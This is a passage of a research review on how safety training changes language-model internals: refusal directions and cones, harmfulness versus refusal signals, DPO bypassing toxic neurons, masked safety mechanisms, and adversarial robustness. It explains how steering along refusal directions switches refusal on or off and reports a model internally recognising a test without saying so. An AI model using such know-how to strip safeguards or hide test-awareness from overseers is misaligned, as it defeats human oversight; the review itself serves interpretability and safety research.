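The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two. Suppose both directions have length 1. A single shared feature with strength 3 adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with strength 3, add 3 + 3 = 6. Because the penalty is the same in both cases, it doesn't favor the shared feature, and one concept may appear as two that seem unrelated.

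Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how much each chat-only feature helped to explain the base model's activity. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features classed as chat-only were not specific to the chat model. The researchers then trained another crosscoder that limited the number of active features instead of using the penalty. The limit does not push the base direction towards zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the features this crosscoder classed as chat-only were specific to the chat model.

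They also scored how well automatically written descriptions of the features matched the texts that activated them. In the first crosscoder, the features most affected by the two errors had much lower scores. In the second, all the features scored about equally well. Some were active when a user stated something false, asked about the model's own feelings, or made particular kinds of request that the model refuses. Much of the apparent obscurity therefore came from the first crosscoder, and the features that chat training had actually added were fairly easy to describe.

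The readable features cover only part of the change, however, much as the trees that pass some cases to a black box cover only the remaining cases. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activity at one layer, replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of it with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activity, and fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a response, but only 59 per cent over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap.

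Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one now active in different contexts. Their results therefore don't contradict feature drift.

The corrected method can miss changes when fine-tuning is narrow, such as training on a single type of harmful request. It limits how many features can be active at once, and according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), those places then go to concepts that both models share, so the crosscoder rarely picks up the few that changed. The proposed remedy reserves part of the dictionary for differences and adds a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activity. The original penalty made fine-tuning look more disruptive than it was, but with a fixed limit and no such remedy, a researcher might conclude that a safety patch had changed nothing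 inside the model.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to train new dictionaries on the same model before and after safety tuning and compare how interpretable their features are. Galichin and colleagues retrained the dictionaries but measured reconstruction, not interpretability. Minder and colleagues scored feature descriptions, but mainly for features specific to the chat model, with no comparable scores for the base model's own features. Both studied chat training in general, which teaches a model to follow instructions and converse as well as to refuse.

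A proper test would need a third version of the model, fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text, to separate the effect of safety training from that of fine-tuning in general. It would also need several dictionaries for each version, because with only one, a difference in scores could be due to chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists among the known problems of sparse autoencoders that their features are unstable between training runs.

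Even then, the result would depend on the tool. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, points out that a sparse autoencoder is a second model, which researchers study in place of the network. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that this second model is mostly unnecessary because the network's own neurons are readable. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

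If this holds up, researchers could make the missing comparison more easily. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position in the network, so they could describe the same neuron before and after safety training without retraining any dictionary.

### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Some newer tools describe a model's activity in text instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn the model's activity into a written description and the other to recover the activity from that description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training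 rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A natural language autoencoder is also fitted to one model, so further fine-tuning could make it outdated, as it could a dictionary.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them down into readable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a network's activity into text is easier and already supports the company's production monitors. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year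 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a more direct sign that models are becoming harder to read than any change in feature similarity, but Lindsey links it to growing capabilities, not to safety training.

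## How refusal is represented after safety training

Dictionaries and crosscoders describe everything that fine-tuning changes in a network. Researchers can also study refusal alone by looking for the network activity that produces it. If safety training adds a compact mechanism for refusing, people might be able to interpret it even though they can't interpret the rest of the network.

### Finding a direction and testing it

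The starting point for most of this work is a study by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded the activity *h* of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At each layer, and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's request, they calculated

*r* = average of *h* on harmful requests − average of *h* on harmless requests

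Suppose a tiny network's activity consists of two numbers, which average (5, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages, *r*, is (3, 1). Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual requests, but not what distinguishes the two sets as a whole. If the second number tracks request length and the harmful requests happen to be longer, *r* partly measures length. An exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, similarly warns that such directions can pick up superficial wording, which makes them look better on familiar data than they are.

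The subtraction shows only that the activity differs, not that the difference causes refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activity directly. Adding (3, 1) to the activity on an average harmless request turns (2, 2) into (5, 3), the average for harmful requests. If the model then refuses, the direction is enough to cause refusal. They also checked whether refusal of harmful requests depends on the direction. They used both tests to choose the best direction for each model from all the layers and positions, then tried it on new requests.

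One direction passed both tests in every model. The researchers added it while Gemma 7B was answering a question about the benefits of yoga, and the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

This is a simple result for networks of this size. A single number, the strength of the activity along *r*, is a good predictor of whether the model will refuse, much as one test near the root of a decision tree can decide most cases. But we can't tell from this number what in the request made it high, and other directions may also work.

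### From one direction to a cone

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions that control refusal besides the one obtained by averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until it controlled refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Their directions had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B normally scores 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Its score fell to 52.8 when they interfered with the averaged direction, and to 56.7 when they interfered with the optimised one. The averaged direction therefore seems to encode something besides refusal.

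They then searched for whole sets of directions that control refusal. Such a set, called a cone, contains every direction of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*'s are at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. With *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The researchers tested 256 directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. More of the directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their activity has more room: 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-weight model, against 1,536 in the one with 1.5 billion.

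Two directions at right angles may still be part of the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that interfering with one direction in early layers changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where interfering with either one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this stricter condition, though those found later tended to have weaker effects.

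Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the cones, because the search trained every direction to produce the same refusals and could have found some that the model rarely uses. They tested one of the independent directions and found that changing the text of a prompt could alter its strength, so ordinary input can at least affect it. If they are right, anyone interpreting refusal has to track perhaps five numbers instead of one. That is still few, but nobody has yet identified what each one represents.

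### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

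In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are related but clearly different. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Some of the similarity arises because the directions were added at high strength. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of those it should answer, which leaves little room for differences. They found the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths, although the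 directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. In an older Qwen model, the direction for incomplete questions hardly changed the refusal rate.

The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led the model to stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgments.

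A sparse autoencoder helped explain this pattern. For each kind of refusal, the researchers selected the features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. Combinations of these features closely reproduced the 11 directions, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. A small core of features appeared in all kinds of refusal, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few.

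This is more structure than a single direction, and much of it can be described in words. But some descriptions depended on the data set the researchers used. Several core features seemed to concern harm with one data set and the limits of the model's abilities with another.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A more basic problem with subtracting averages is that models usually refuse harmful requests, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At two points in the prompt, they compared the model's activity on these requests with its activity on harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it accepted.

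| Request | Model's response | Closest group at the last token of the request | Closest group at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | accepts | harmful | accepted |
| Harmless | refuses | harmless | refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal activity at the end of a request reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to respond wrongly. After the markers that the chat format adds, the activity reflected whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

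Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They asked the model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". It still did when they added the refusal direction, but it answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction.

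Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. But a push towards refusal would also produce words like "No". When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but not whether adding the refusal direction changes the model's judgment. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may be shallow and mostly elicit words of refusal, rather than represent a decision to decline.

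They also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. This may not conflict with the 11 different directions that Joad and colleagues found, because many of those came from requests that were not dangerous. Joad and colleagues also recorded activity close to the start of the response, and say that their analysis could have missed earlier signals about the request.

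The separation between harmfulness and refusal makes the network more complicated to describe, but it also makes the network's internal signals more useful to read. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that uses only the harmfulness signal. On harmful requests with persuasive wording, it was 75 per cent accurate for a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Monitoring only refusals would have missed many requests that the network represented internally as harmful.

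*HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The harmfulness signal should then better predict whether the model will refuse. Someone explaining the model would have less need to account for cases where the two signals disagree, although the paper aims to improve safety, not interpretability.

Safety training may not have created either signal. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and others, which found that base models already refuse a fair number of requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. This fits the idea of feature drift.

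### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Directions describe the finished model but don't show what training changed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 medium, a small older model, before and after training against toxic language, such as insults and slurs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other.

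Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons of the kind Lee and colleagues studied. Each neuron has a key, which determines when it becomes active, and a value, which it then adds to the model's activity. They found neurons whose values push the model towards swear words and insults. Subtracting one such value from the activity reduced toxicity, which confirmed that the value contributed to it.

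Training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the keys and values of the toxic neurons barely changed, and every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted their inputs away from the regions that activate them.

Safety training can make a toxic neuron almost inactive through many small changes to earlier neurons. Suppose the toxic neuron becomes active when its input is above zero, and on some prompt the input is 0.8. Training changes 5,000 earlier neurons so that each lowers this input by 0.0002. No single change is noticeable, but together they lower the input by 1, to −0.2, and the toxic neuron stays almost inactive.

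Many of the changes even look backwards, because the values of earlier neurons mostly moved in the opposite direction to the overall shift. Most of these neurons are inactive on a given prompt, which in GPT-2 means their output is slightly below zero. Multiplying a backward change by this negative output reverses it, so it contributes to the overall shift. Someone who read the weight changes without knowing this would conclude that training had pushed the model the wrong way.

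### Most of the effect lies elsewhere

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, found that silencing the toxic neurons explains only a small part of the improvement. The researchers set selected neurons in four models before DPO to the average activity they would have after it. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, toxicity should fall about as far as it does with full DPO training.

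| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons account for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction, while the four groups in the last column account for most or all of it. The neurons in these four groups are grouped by whether their values point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was above or below zero before training. Training shifted each group's activity in the direction that reduces toxicity.

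But the four groups contain between 52 and 58 per cent of all neurons. Most of the other neurons moved slightly towards toxicity, which is why changing only the four groups sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did. No short list of neurons explains the result, so the original account was simpler than the mechanism it described.

After safety training, neurons that point towards toxicity become less active, and neurons that point away from it become more active. Yang and colleagues tested this pattern by changing neuron activity in the same way without any training. The edited models could match or beat DPO on toxicity, although their text usually scored lower on a measure of quality. A reader can therefore understand the overall pattern without being able to trace it through individual neurons.

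### A small change that applies to unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a more selective mechanism in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, the second study of what training changes. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Whether a request is safe depends on both parts. For example, designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both acceptable, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small models on this language and then applied three kinds of safety training, including DPO. The models learned to respond to unsafe inputs with a special empty token that stood for a refusal.

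In all three cases, training changed the weights slightly, which moved unsafe inputs towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs for which the layer's weighted sums are zero. For a single unit with weights 2 and −1, the null space includes (1, 2) and (2, 4). Such inputs have no effect on the unit's output. Safe inputs mostly passed through as before, so the activity formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests.

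This is close to a readable rule, with a condition (the request looks unsafe) and an effect (block the usual processing). But the condition depends on the model's internal activity, and only indirectly on the meaning of the request. Jain and colleagues found that the change has little effect on unsafe inputs whose activity resembles that of safe ones. Summarising the mechanism as "blocks unsafe requests" would therefore describe its purpose rather than its behaviour.

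Similar tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B compared each base model with its chat version. These comparisons isolate the effect of safety training less well, because they cover chat training as a whole.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) gives reason for more scepticism. It cites earlier studies that located small sets of weights important for safety and froze them during further fine-tuning, which was not enough to keep the models safe. If those weights were the whole mechanism, freezing them should have helped more.

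### Why a detour leaves more to explain

Before training, someone who wanted to know whether one of GPT-2's toxic neurons would become active had to compare its key *k* with the activity *h*. Afterwards, they have to work out

*k* · (*h* + *δ*)

where *δ* is the shift that training added, which can differ from one prompt to the next. The old neuron is still there, so the reader has to understand both what it would do and what usually prevents it. They also need to know on which prompts the shift is too small.

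Refusal after safety training works more like an exception added at the top of a rule list than like a doctor's edit to an additive model. The exception leaves all the old rules in place below it, whereas a doctor who flattens a misleading bump in an additive model removes it completely. Refusal is harder to read than the exception because the trained model has no separate line that states it.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the training objective favours bypassing a model's toxic regions over eliminating them. DPO penalises a model for departing too far from its original behaviour, which encourages many small changes over the removal of a few parts. The lender's tree grew for a similar reason when a repair kept its original first test. Lee and colleagues ask whether training could eliminate the toxic regions instead, which would leave only one mechanism to explain.

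*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had been further trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One of them, based on Llama 3 8B, gave harmful responses to 33 per cent of the requests in a standard test. Adding safety reminders and examples to the prompt reduced this to between 17 and 27 per cent, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88 per cent to between 75 and 81. Removing neurons associated with reasoning also made the model safer, while removing neurons at random did not.

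Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training masks the safety mechanism without removing it. Predicting how such a model will respond to a dangerous request would therefore require understanding its original ability to answer, the mechanism that suppresses the answer, and the later training that masks that mechanism. They also note that these reasoning models were not built from safety-trained models, so the hidden mechanism may come partly from the original training text.

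### Does stronger safety training concentrate refusal?

Latent adversarial training makes safety training more demanding by disturbing the network's internal activity while it learns. An algorithm searches for small changes to this activity that would make the model respond badly, and the model learns to respond well despite them. One might expect this to spread refusal over more directions, so that no single disturbance could affect all of it.

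Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected this too in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained further with disturbances to the numbers that represent each input token, and one trained further with disturbances to the activity at the fourth layer. For each version, they paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in activity between the two requests in each pair. They then calculated how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions.

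| Safety training | First direction | Second direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| With disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| With disturbed internal activity | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Disturbing the model's internal activity during training concentrated its representation of refusal, while disturbing its inputs spread the representation slightly. With the internal disturbances, the top two directions account for 74 per cent of the variation, up from 54. Abbas and colleagues correctly conclude that a single direction now describes refusal better, but the first direction contributed only about five percentage points of this increase. Roughly three-quarters of it came from the second direction, which used to be negligible and now accounts for more than a third as much variation as the first, so an analysis has to follow both directions to capture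 most of the gain.

The new second direction might relate to the difference between recognising harm and refusing, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test what either direction means. Some of the variation may not concern refusal, because the paired harmful and harmless requests differ in much more than danger. One harmless request, for example, asks for three tips for staying healthy. Training with disturbed activity made the representation more compact, but harmful and harmless requests also overlapped more in simple two-dimensional plots of the activity at several layers.

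The study covers a single model, with one version for each kind of training, so another run might give different percentages. The version trained with disturbed inputs is a useful control because it also received extra training, yet its representation did not become more concentrated. This suggests that where training applies the disturbance matters more than the amount of training.

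## Robustness training in image classifiers and decision trees

Abbas and colleagues compared training methods that disturb a language model while it learns. The idea comes from image classifiers. A classifier may correctly label a photo of a dog, then label it a cat after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Training networks to resist them is the best-known case in which a safety requirement seemed to make models easier to interpret.

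### Training against the worst small change

The requirement is that the output stays the same for every small change to the input. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and a largest permitted change ε,

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

Nobody can test every possible change to a photo. Adversarial training therefore searches for the most harmful one and trains the network on it. It looks for the weights θ that solve

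min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here *y* is the correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training images. For each image, the algorithm changes the image in several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, keeping the total change within ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats this throughout training.

This encourages the network to meet the constraint but doesn't guarantee it. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares networks of the same type trained with and without attacks. It uses ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, and a simpler version with nine broad classes such as dogs and birds.

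| Data and training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes, standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 classes, adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Nine classes, standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Nine classes, adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |

### Why robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an imaginary data set to explain why robustness training can reduce accuracy. One feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time. Many other features, say 10,000, are weak. Each averages 0.04 in one class and −0.04 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it nearly always has the correct sign.

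An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves that average from 0.04 to −0.04 and reverses nearly every prediction, but the shift is far too small to flip the strong feature. Adversarial training on these data produces a linear classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on the ordinary data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

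The robust classifier is much easier to read because it uses one feature instead of 10,000, but it makes more errors. Linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the answer, while adversarial training kept only a few strongly related ones.

### Clearer gradients and features

Tsipras and colleagues also drew pictures of the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the loss. The pictures looked like noise for standard networks but showed edges and other recognisable parts of the object for robust ones. The researchers described these experiments as exploratory.

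Engstrom and colleagues altered one photo until its numbers in the layer just before the output nearly matched those of a second photo. With a standard network, the altered photo often still looked like the first one, but with a robust network it came to resemble the second. They also altered images to raise just one of these numbers as far as possible. In the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. Standard networks usually need extra rules that favour natural-looking images to produce such patterns, which makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the rules.

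The usual explanation is that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them will rely on features closer to the ones people use. Two results support a general link between robustness and readable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that such gradients also appear in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers on many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became more robust.

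However, more robustness doesn't always make a model easier to interpret. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients looked meaningful at intermediate levels of robustness, but that both accuracy and the readability of the gradients declined when robustness training went too far. The study assessed the gradients with an automatic measure of visual similarity.

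### Does a clear picture describe the computation?

An image of a classifier's gradients can look meaningful without explaining the model. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily with no effect on its loss or accuracy. For example, a classifier might give each photo a cat score and a dog score and choose the higher one. Adding the same amount to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged, but if that amount depended on the pixels along the outline of a teapot, the gradient of each score would show a teapot.

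This trick doesn't affect the pictures by Tsipras and colleagues, which are based on the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Robust classifiers are also harder to manipulate in this way, since their training relies on the gradients. But even an accurate gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image, not how the layers turn pixels into an answer.

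Few studies have tested whether people understand robust networks better. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the largest such test, with more than 1,900 participants and nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw example images that activated one unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new photos would activate it more. When the examples were synthetic, people did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the standard one. When the examples were real photos, people did better with every network than they had with synthetic images, scoring around 80 per cent, and most differences between networks were not significant. Robustness therefore seems to have improved the synthetic images more than it made the units easier to understand.

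Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, generated images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while still activating the same output unit, such as the one for cups. They asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. When the images differed from the reference in their pixels, people recognised those from a robust network more easily than those from a standard one. When the images differed in the activity they produced in a deep layer, those from the robust network became harder to recognise and those from the standard network became easier, so the robust network lost much of its advantage.

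### Fewer features, but not always

Much of the recent work that studies robust networks with sparse autoencoders concerns superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attackers exploit this overlap by slightly activating many features, which together activate one that should have stayed off. They found that sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features reconstructed the activations of robust image networks better than those of standard ones. They take this as evidence of less superposition, though they acknowledge that it is indirect.

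In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that robust networks drop the features that attackers can change most easily. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, though, so the result may not hold for networks where the difference is smaller.

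Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also add features. They measured the effective number of features, F, from each feature's share *p* of the total activity:

F = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

F measures the effective number of features in a network, based on how evenly they share its activity. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, but if one has 97 per cent of the activity and the others have 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2. Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value on simple two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten classes. F was more likely to rise in larger networks. In one image network, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose to as much as four times its original value in the deep layers.

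This may explain why the results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to learn 1,000 classes, although the two studies also used different measures. Bereska and colleagues point out that if robust networks were more readable only because they had fewer features, the number of features should have fallen everywhere.

### Smaller circuits at high accuracy

Counting features doesn't show how many parts of a network someone must follow to explain a behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured that number in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Elimadi trained two copies further on the same text, but also trained one to withstand disturbances to the numbers that represent each token. Both copies still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right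 name more than 99 per cent of the time.

Elimadi then looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that reproduces this behaviour. The test keeps the chosen connections and feeds all the others with activity from a prompt in which the names are swapped. If Y is the strength of the model's preference for the correct name, the circuit's faithfulness is

(Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_full − Y_swapped)

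For example, if Y is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything swapped and 2.4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80 per cent.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model also used 26 per cent fewer sparse-autoencoder features on this task, but its circuit was smaller only when the explanation had to be nearly complete. The smaller circuits at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other robust versions and with a different training text. The sizes are rough because the search tried only certain numbers of connections. The study covers one small model and one task, on which both versions performed equally well. A circuit with 2,000 connections is still far too large to follow by hand.

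### When a tree can be small, accurate and robust

For decision trees, researchers can prove when robustness and readability go together. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, start with data whose *d* features all lie between −1 and 1. The data are *r*-separated if any two examples with different labels differ by at least 2*r* on at least one feature:

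max_i |*x*_i − *x′*_i| ≥ 2*r*

A tree then exists with no training errors and a depth of at most 6*d*/*r*. The proof divides each feature's range into pieces about *r* wide, which also makes the tree robust around every training example. But this limit is much too high to ensure a readable tree, since it allows a depth of 120 with ten features and *r* = 0.5.

Well-separated data can still require a very large decision tree. Suppose each of *d* features is either −1 or 1, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. These data are 1-separated, yet a tree needs at least *a* × 2^*d* nodes to reach an accuracy of 0.5 + *a*. With 20 features, even 60 per cent accuracy takes at least about 105,000 nodes.

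Small models require a stronger condition, linear separation with a margin γ. There must be weights, with absolute values that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the features is at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one. At least one single-feature test then does better than guessing, and a standard learner can reach an error rate *e* with a tree of size

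(1/*e*)^O(1/γ²)

where O hides a constant factor. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features. The tree may still not be robust, because a tiny change at the first test can send a case into a completely different branch.

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore use a risk score, which adds up points for the conditions a case meets and compares the total with a threshold. The score needs on the order of log(1/*e*)/γ² conditions. They first reverse some features so that higher values always favour a positive answer, which makes the score monotone. Before training, they also lower every feature of each positive example by γ/2 and raise every feature of each negative example by the same amount.

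Suppose the finished score correctly classifies a lowered positive example. Changing the original example by up to γ/2 per feature leaves it at least as high as the lowered version on every feature, so the score, being monotone, must still classify it as positive. The same argument works in reverse for negative examples. The shift halves the margin, so the bound on the number of conditions becomes four times as large. In this proof, robustness can therefore make the model longer, but the score stays short if the margin is wide.

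Real data often don't meet these conditions. In the COMPAS data, many people with the same recorded features have different outcomes, so no model can classify them all correctly. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove about 35 per cent of the cases to make the classes linearly separable. Even when they removed few cases, the margin was often tiny. On heart-disease data it was 0.0003 after they removed 11 per cent of the cases, which makes 1/γ² about 11 million. The risk scores they trained on these data still averaged only 9.5 terms and were 82 per cent accurate, so the theorem doesn't explain why they were so short.

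### Are robust trees smaller in practice?

Robust training may favour smaller trees, because each extra test can give an attacker more answers to change. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change it by 0.05. A test at 0.4, with a different label on each side, lets the attacker change the answer for the 10 per cent of cases between 0.35 and 0.45. Another such test at 0.7 exposes a further 10 per cent. An extra test is worth adding only if it corrects more cases than it exposes, so the attack works much like a penalty for each leaf.

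*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) presents a method for finding the decision tree that is most accurate under attack. On some data sets, trees with a depth of only 1 or 2 reached the upper limit on accuracy under attack, so a larger tree could not have done better.

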